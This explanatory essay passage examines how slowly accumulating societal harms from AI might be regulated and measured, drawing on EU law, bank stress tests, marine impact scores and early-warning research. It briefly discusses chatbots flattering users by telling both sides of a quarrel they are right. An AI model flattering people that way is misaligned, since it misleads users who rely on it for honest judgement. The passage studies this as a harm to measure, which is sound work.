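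The second requirement is the main obstacle. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of it and conclude that a risk probably counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The tendency to flatter users might fail this test, because in one comparison of 17 models, the more capable ones gave in to users less often. A lawyer could reply that advanced models do more harm overall because they have more users and argue more convincingly. Hacker and colleagues make a similar case for counting false statements by AI (*hallucinations*), but think the requirement leaves little room to include them.

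A model can also stop counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, although it is no safer than before. A small model might never count as one, even if thousands of hospitals use it.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
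- harmful manipulation

The first three risks mostly concern sudden disasters. Companies that follow the code must also look for other risks, and the relevant characteristics it lists include having compounding effects and being hard to reverse. Slow harms could therefore qualify, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will pay much attention to risks outside the four.

Incident reports will not catch slowly accumulating harms early either. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a result such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If engineers gradually forget how to restart a power grid, there is no incident to report until the grid fails.

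The Act does recognise accumulation in one place, its ban on AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. According to the preamble, this includes harm that builds up over time. But the ban applies to a particular system that distorts someone's behaviour, and most of the harms in the accumulative hypothesis are not caused by any single system.

### Which rules apply now

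The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they took effect on 27 July. The amendments postponed the rules for *high-risk* uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they did not withdraw any rules already in force, including those for general-purpose models.

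The dates for the AI Act below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

| Rule | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for companies that break those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| DSA risk assessment for ChatGPT | By January 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
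| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties cover its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unclear how far these duties extend to a conversation about a quarrel, where the chatbot may not search for anything.

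### Slow harms from many companies

The table shows how the systemic risk rules would probably apply to the five AI harms considered so far. Courts have not ruled on most of these questions.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds that make people hostile or unhappy | Covered on the largest platforms | Probably not covered, since a ranking system is not usually a general-purpose model |
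| Chatbots that flatter users | Perhaps covered for ChatGPT's search function | Perhaps covered as harmful manipulation |
| Loss of public knowledge | No clear category | No clear category |
| Doubt about genuine recordings | Partly covered, as a risk to elections and public debate | Partly covered, if it results from harmful manipulation |
| Loss of professional skills | Not covered | Probably not covered, though separate rules for medical devices may help |

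Even where the laws cover a harm, they work poorly when many companies cause it together. Suppose ten companies each run a search engine with 40 million monthly users in the EU. Together they have up to 400 million users, but each is below the DSA's threshold, so none has to assess its systemic risks. If each had 50 million users, all ten would have to assess their risks, but each would cover only its own service. A company that caused a tenth of the harm could accurately report that its contribution was small.

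The law allows a company to start from the condition of public debate, consider how other platforms affect it, and work with them to reduce the total harm. But nothing gives the company the data it would need to do this, and its competitors have little reason to share theirs.

Article 35 also requires national regulators and the Commission to publish a joint report each year on the most important and recurring risks across the large platforms. This is the closest European equivalent of the regional assessments that environmental researchers recommend. However, the report mainly compiles risks that companies and others have identified. It does not have to measure how much public debate has deteriorated or set a combined limit for the companies.

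Hacker and colleagues would remove the references to the most advanced models and the EU market from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They also want companies that combine AI with platforms to assess the combination, because a feed can show a model's mistake to millions of people. They distinguish between the risks of one widely used model and the risks that arise when several models fail in similar ways. These changes would bring more slow harms under the law, but they would not by themselves make anyone responsible for the total harm, because each company would still assess its own product.

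### Proposals based on environmental law

Legal claims usually need a victim who can show personal damage. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that this leaves a gap in legal protection when AI harms society as a whole. If a society's elections become less fair, for example, every citizen loses something, but few can prove that they lost more than anyone else. Smuha distinguishes this *societal harm* from harm to individuals and harm to particular groups.

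She proposes borrowing three kinds of protection from EU environmental law. Developers would have to assess the effects of their systems on society and let the public comment. Public bodies would monitor those effects independently and publish their findings. People would also gain the right to obtain information, take part in decisions about AI, and go to court without having to show that AI had harmed them personally. Environmental groups can already bring some cases of this kind over damage to nature.

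The DSA and the AI Act, which came later, include parts of the first proposal but less of the other two. Independent monitoring would be the most useful against accumulation, because a public body could track doctors' unaided skills or the supply of public answers regardless of which company's software people used. The right to sue would need a standard to enforce, because a judge can't easily decide that a society has lost too much public knowledge if the law doesn't say how much it must keep.

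Environmental law is also a flawed model. Canada had assessments, public consultation and courts, and its officials still approved thousands of wells and roads one at a time. Copying these procedures for AI without requiring someone to judge the combined effect would probably have the same result.

### How a stress test finds lost resilience

Vredenburgh suggests learning from banking. In the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, deregulation led banks to keep less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the smaller reserves caused no failures that might have led to stricter rules. After the crisis, central banks made much more use of *stress tests*, which estimate whether banks would survive a specified shock.

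Suppose three banks each hold €16 billion in cash, and each reduces this to €10 billion over twenty years. In an ordinary bad year, customers withdraw €15 billion from one bank, which borrows the missing €5 billion from the other two, so nothing seems wrong. But if customers withdrew €15 billion from all three at once, the banks would need €45 billion and have only €30 billion.

A regulator could calculate the effect of such a panic every year. The banks would pass this test with reserves of €16 billion each and fail once they held less than €15 billion each, possibly many years before a real panic. The regulator could do this without predicting the panic or explaining why reserves had fallen.

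The regulator would have to test the banks together. If it tested each bank separately and assumed that the other two could lend all their cash, the banks would keep passing until each had only €5 billion. A regulator that approves a thousand AI products separately makes the same mistake.

A health ministry could do something similar for AI. It might choose two weeks without AI software in every hospital in a region as the scenario, and decide in advance how large a backlog was acceptable. The laboratory in the earlier example processes 600 tests a day with software, and its staff could once do 300 by hand. If the largest acceptable backlog were 5,000 tests, the laboratory would exceed this limit once its staff could do fewer than about 243 a day. If their capacity fell steadily from 300 to 150 over ten years, this would happen after about four years. By examining all the hospitals at once,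 the ministry would also notice if they all planned to send their tests to the same neighbour.

This approach avoids much of the argument about causes, because the ministry could require the laboratory to train its staff without proving which company's software had weakened their skills. EU law already requires something similar of banks, which must test how they would cope if their computer systems or an important technology supplier failed.

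Stress tests can still give false reassurance. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test whose scenario was too mild, and four months later the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. A test of AI could also be too mild if it assumed a one-hour outage, or if hospitals brought in their most experienced staff for the day. Trust is also harder to test than cash or laboratory work, since a government can't issue a false flood warning to find out who believes it. Vredenburgh accepts that measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI will take more research.

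### Cost, vagueness and control of speech

Risk assessments take time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small competitors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly delayed the problem. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues warn that overlapping laws may produce duplicate or conflicting assessments. Assessing the total harm across companies could reduce some of this work. If twenty companies each have to study teenagers' mental health, one shared study would probably be cheaper and more informative than twenty separate ones.

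Vagueness is a more basic problem, because a company can't comply with a duty it doesn't understand. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who describe a *convergence problem*: computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers may all describe systemic risk in reasonable but incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between them. Other critics fear that companies will produce impressive documents that make nobody safer. Banking supervisors have clearer legal duties and can count cash reserves, but there is no comparable measure of the health of public debate.

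Vague duties also give officials power over what people read. The DSA requires platforms to reduce harm to public debate, but people disagree about what harms it. A government could call its critics' posts a systemic risk and press a company to hide them, and a company worried about a large fine might remove legal posts without being asked.

The Commission says the TikTok case is not about removing content. But if TikTok shows fewer legal videos about sadness, the people who make them will lose viewers, and some of those videos may help people who feel alone. The danger is smaller if a rule covers the design of a feed and mentions no subject or opinion. For example, a rule requiring platforms to respect a user's request to see less of something would protect a government's supporters and critics equally, though it would do little about a false rumour that users were eager to read.

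## Adding the harms together: scores, interactions and warning signs

A regulator that wanted to limit the total harm from AI would first need a way to measure it. Marine scientists have a similar problem, because fishing, pollution and warming damage the same waters but have no common unit. They have combined these stressors into a single score, run experiments to see how they interact, and looked for statistical signs that an ecosystem is about to shift. Researchers could try all three on AI harms, though most of the methods' weaknesses would probably be worse there.

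### How the ocean score works

Halpern, Walbridge and colleagues (2008), in *A Global Map of Human Impact on Marine Ecosystems*, divided the ocean into squares of one square kilometre. They mapped 17 stressors, such as fishing and polluted runoff, and 20 types of ecosystem, such as coral reefs, which served as the valued components. Each square's score is a sum over every stressor *i* and every component *j*:

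impact score = sum of (Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ)

- D is the intensity of the stressor in that square, from 0 to 1.
- E is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is not.
- μ is how vulnerable the component is to the stressor, from 0 to 4, in the judgement of experts.

Suppose a square contains only a coral reef, with fishing at an intensity of 0.5 and warming at 0.8. If the reef's vulnerability is 2 to fishing and 3 to warming, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4.

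The map showed some human impact in every square, and fairly high to very high scores in 41 per cent of the ocean. To check the method, the team compared its scores with independent assessments of 16 regions containing coral reefs. The scores accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in the regions' condition. That is good for such a simple formula, but reefs are only one of the 20 ecosystems.

*Cumulative impacts to global marine ecosystems projected to more than double by midcentury* (Halpern, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) projects that the global score will rise by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 by about 2050. Ocean warming and the loss of fish are likely to contribute most, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Human impact on the ocean will double by 2050, UCSB scientists warn*.

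*Spatial and temporal changes in cumulative human impacts on the world's ocean* (Halpern, Frazier and colleagues, 2015) describes the score as a prediction of an ecosystem's condition, not a measurement of it. The formula assumes that ecosystems respond in proportion to stress, so it makes no allowance for thresholds, and doubling the score does not mean doubling the damage.

The score also leaves out past damage. A fishing ground that trawlers emptied decades ago can score low if the boats have left. The same method would have given leaded petrol a score near zero soon after the US ban, when most of the people it had harmed were still alive.

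### An invented score for AI

The table applies the formula to three AI stressors in one region. The valued components are people's belief in genuine emergency warnings and hospital staff's ability to work without AI. All the numbers are invented, including the weights from two imaginary expert panels.

| Stressor | Intensity | Panel A's weights (warnings, skills) | Panel A's score | Panel B's weights (warnings, skills) | Panel B's score |
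|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds ranked for engagement | 0.9 | 1.5, 0 | 1.35 | 0.5, 0 | 0.45 |
| Fabricated media | 0.3 | 3, 0 | 0.90 | 3, 0 | 0.90 |
| AI software in hospitals | 0.5 | 0, 2 | 1.00 | 0, 3.5 | 1.75 |
| **Total** | | | **3.25** | | **3.10** |

The panels get nearly the same total, but Panel A ranks feeds first and Panel B ranks them last. A government would therefore regulate different companies depending on which panel it asked.

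The weights seem to matter less for the ocean. When Halpern and his colleagues left them out in 2008 and just added up the stressors, the result still accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the full scores. But that test compared places, and stressors from land tend to overlap in the same coastal waters, so those waters look bad whichever stressor an expert considers worst. The weights matter much more for deciding which stressor to tackle first.

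Marine scientists could also check their scores against real reefs. Nobody has a comparable independent measure of how well a society copes with emergencies, so researchers could not tell which panel was right.

The intensities would also be hard to set. In the 2015 study, an intensity of 1 meant the highest level of a stressor recorded in either period, so a higher level in future would mean recalculating all the earlier scores. AI use is growing so fast that this could happen every year.

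The formula can even make a region look safer because the region lacks something people need. If this region had no hospital, E would be 0 for hospital skills, and Panel B's total would fall from 3.10 to 1.35. But the residents would still depend on the next region's hospital and its staff.

A score is more useful for tracking change, if researchers calculate it the same way each time. *Recent pace of change in human impact on the world's ocean* (Halpern, Frazier and colleagues, 2019) found that the median score rose from 0.59 in 2003 to 1.0 in 2013. About three-quarters of the global increase came from more frequent episodes of unusually warm water. Anyone who saw only the total might have thought all 14 stressors in the study were getting much worse.

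### Whether harms simply add up

The ocean score assumes that the effects of different stressors are additive. *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain, Kroeker and Halpern, 2008) tested this assumption by reviewing 171 experiments that exposed marine life to two or more stressors. The effects were additive in 26 per cent of the experiments, synergistic in 36 per cent and antagonistic in 38 per cent.

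When the reviewers combined all the experiments, the interaction was synergistic, but it was antagonistic for plants and other organisms that make their own food, and for whole communities of species. Adding a third stressor changed the interaction significantly in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies. Since most real ecosystems face more than two stressors, the reviewers think synergies may be quite common in nature.

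The share of studies that find synergies depends partly on how synergy is defined. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* compares two other reviews, one that found synergies in over half of its studies and one that found them in only a third. The first counted almost any result that was greater than expected from the separate effects, while the second required the joint effect to exceed their sum. That requirement can be too strict when the outcome is death, as with the trout in the lake.

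Small experiments are also likely to miss interactions. *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions* explains that researchers usually start by assuming that the effects of stressors add up, then look for evidence against that assumption. If an experiment is too small to provide that evidence, researchers will record two interacting stressors as additive.

These marine experiments are a reason to doubt any forecast that just adds AI harms up, since only about a quarter of the results were additive, or that assumes every harm makes every other one worse, since antagonism was about as common as synergy. However, marine life is a poor guide to how people respond to chatbots and fake videos.

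Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three stressors, each either present or absent, require eight groups, and ten require 1,024. *Moving Beyond Silos in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Hodgson, Halpern and Essington, 2019) puts the practical limit for such experiments at about three stressors. Maps can include ten or more, but usually only by assuming that the effects are additive.

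### An experiment on two AI harms

No published study appears to have measured whether two AI harms reinforce each other. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* how AI's environmental harms might amplify one another, but they rely on a literature review and six interviews and call any quantification uncertain. Fang and colleagues varied two things at once in their four-week chatbot trial, but both were features of a single product.

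A better test would combine two harms that researchers already know how to vary separately, such as hostile posts in a feed and flattery from a chatbot. It would be hard to justify exposing people to extra harm, so the experiment could start with people who already use both products and improve one, the other, both or neither for three months. Everyone would then take part in a simulated flood, in which they receive a mixture of genuine and fake messages and decide whether to leave home. The results might look like this (the percentages are invented):

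| What people used for three months | Share who followed the genuine evacuation order |
|---|---|
| Improved feed and improved chatbot | 80% |
| Ordinary feed, improved chatbot | 76% |
| Improved feed, ordinary chatbot | 77% |
| Ordinary feed and ordinary chatbot | 68% |

Hostile posts alone reduce the share by 4 points and flattery alone by 3, so if the effects were additive, the share among people exposed to both would be 73 per cent. Treating the effects as independent, as in the trout example, also gives about 73 per cent (80 × 0.95 × 0.9625), because both effects are small. The actual share is 68 per cent, so the interaction reduces it by another 5 points.

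The experiment would need about 9,200 people, almost twice as many as the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. Detecting an interaction half that size would require about 36,500. A follow-up survey some months later would show whether any of the effects lasted.

This design can find only interactions within one person. Many of the interactions in Bales's model, such as the loop between disinformation and unemployment, also involve institutions and whole economies. A hospital drill could test a small example of an interaction within an institution. Some teams would lose their AI software, some would receive forged instructions, and some would face both.

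### Signs that a threshold is near

Even a good measure of the total harm would not show how much more a society could take. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), review a way to detect an approaching threshold without knowing where it is. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they get close to a threshold. Similarly, if a bowl gradually becomes shallower, a marble nudged inside it takes longer to roll back to the middle, well before the bowl is flat enough for the marble to roll away.

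Slower recovery has two side effects that researchers can measure without nudging anything. Suppose a hospital's backlog is disturbed every month by staff illness, broken equipment and so on, and a fixed share *a* of any deviation from normal is still there a month later:

this month's deviation = *a* × last month's deviation + new disturbance

The share *a* is also the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each month resembles the one before. As *a* approaches 1, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so the backlog swings more widely:

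variance of the backlog = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − *a*²)

The disturbances are the same size in every row of this table:

| Share of a deviation left after a month (*a*) | Months to recover by 90% | Typical swing, relative to one month's disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 44.9 | 3.2 |

Scheffer and colleagues show the same pattern in a computer model of a harvested animal population. When heavier harvesting brought the population close to collapse, its autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and its typical swings became almost six times as large.

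Some evidence comes from real lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored the lake next to it for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and cloudy for years before it became permanently cloudy.

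Evidence from human societies is much thinner. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* examines the archaeological record leading up to two social transformations in the US Southwest before the Spanish arrived. Settlement sizes became more variable before each one. But archaeologists chose these societies because they were known to have changed. To learn how often this sign is a false alarm, they would also have to study societies where settlement sizes became more variable but no transformation followed.

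### False alarms and missed collapses

Rising variance can be a false alarm. Under the variance formula, if the disturbances double in size, the swings double too, even if the system recovers as quickly as before. For example, polls of trust in the news might become more erratic only because there were more scandals. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs even though they have no threshold of this kind.

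A collapse can also come without warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) found that the most common signs can be absent even in fairly simple ecological models. A system may recover slowly from one kind of disturbance and quickly from all the others, so researchers who track the wrong thing will see nothing unusual. The signs also cannot predict shocks, and a large enough shock can push a system into a new state while it is still far from the point where small disturbances would.

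*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signs on long records from nine lakes. It examined plant and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 cases, and only four had gone through the kind of shift the theory describes. Most methods predicted these shifts no better than chance.

One machine-learning method caught 92 per cent of the approaching shifts in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms in 80 per cent of the cases where no shift was approaching. Suppose a government used a method this accurate to monitor 100 public services, five of which were really approaching a threshold. It would get about 81 alarms, and fewer than five of them would be correct, while picking 81 services at random would catch about four of the five.

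The records in that study covered between nine and 30 years. Hardly any AI product has existed in the same form for even two years, so a change in the data could reflect a new model instead of a weaker society. O'Brien and colleagues suggest measuring stability directly, without assuming that a threshold exists. A stress test does roughly this for human institutions.

### What 272 experts expect

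When measurements are missing, researchers can ask experts to compare the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a team led from MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw everyone's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

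The survey covered 24 areas of risk. For each area they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was in the next five years. If governments and companies took no additional measures, their average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent in 18 of the 24 areas. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5 per cent) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent). With practical, cost-effective measures, five areas stayed above 10 per cent, including inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5 per cent.

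"Catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning here than in the accumulative hypothesis. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion (about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output), or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

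Estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In forecasting tournaments that defined it as at least 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The tournaments also had different participants from the survey, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

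Adding the 18 probabilities together would be a mistake. If each were exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the areas were independent, but 10 per cent if any single disaster counted in all 18. The survey had no question about the combined probability, and the areas clearly overlap. For example, experts had to rate disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions separately, although the two are linked.

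The survey is also poorly suited to slow harms. Five years is a short time for skills or public knowledge to disappear, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic cyberattack than a catastrophic gradual change. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. Part of the gap may arise because only people with relevant expertise (34 to 163 per risk) rated severity.

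These expert ratings could serve as rough weights in an AI impact score, since the weights for the ocean also came from experts. But nobody has checked the ratings against a measurable outcome comparable to the condition of a reef. A government would learn more by starting to measure the things it wants to protect.

### A feasible set of indicators

A country could begin tracking the following indicators with existing methods. Several need no cooperation from AI companies.

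| Indicator | Baseline | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backlog after a simulated two-week outage of AI software | The first drill, or records from before the software arrived | Unannounced drills run by the health ministry | Drills are expensive, and staff may try harder than usual |
| Time to clear the backlog after ordinary computer failures | Incident records from before the hospital adopted AI | Hospital and regulator logs | Failures differ in severity, and better equipment can hide lost skills |
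| Share of genuine and fake video clips that people believe | The first year's results | A yearly survey of a new random sample | People are more suspicious in a test, and the fakes keep improving |
| Share of residents who follow a real evacuation order | Similar storms or floods before 2022 | Surveys after each disaster | Disasters are rare, and no two are alike |
| Share of new software faults with a correct public answer within 30 days | Faults from 2015 to 2022, using the Stack Overflow archive | A random sample of faults, checked by programmers | Answers may move to sites the researchers do not search |
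| Anger and hostility in ranked feeds, compared with chronological ones | The February 2023 audit of Twitter | Volunteers with a browser extension | It measures what people see, not what it does to them |
| How often popular chatbots tell both sides of a quarrel that they are right | The oldest models still available | A fixed set of quarrels, kept secret from developers | A chatbot can flatter people in ways the test does not cover |

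Combining the seven results into one score would bring back the problem of choosing weights and could hide a serious decline. If people became better at recognising fakes while hospitals lost the ability to work without software, the total might not change. Publishing the results separately would avoid both problems.

The government should expect some false alarms whatever limits it sets for these results. If each of the seven indicators had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there would be a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, but only about a 4 per cent chance of two or more. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a recession could easily affect several indicators at once. A sensible rule might be to repeat the measurement when one indicator gets worse and to hold a full emergency drill when two get worse in the same region.
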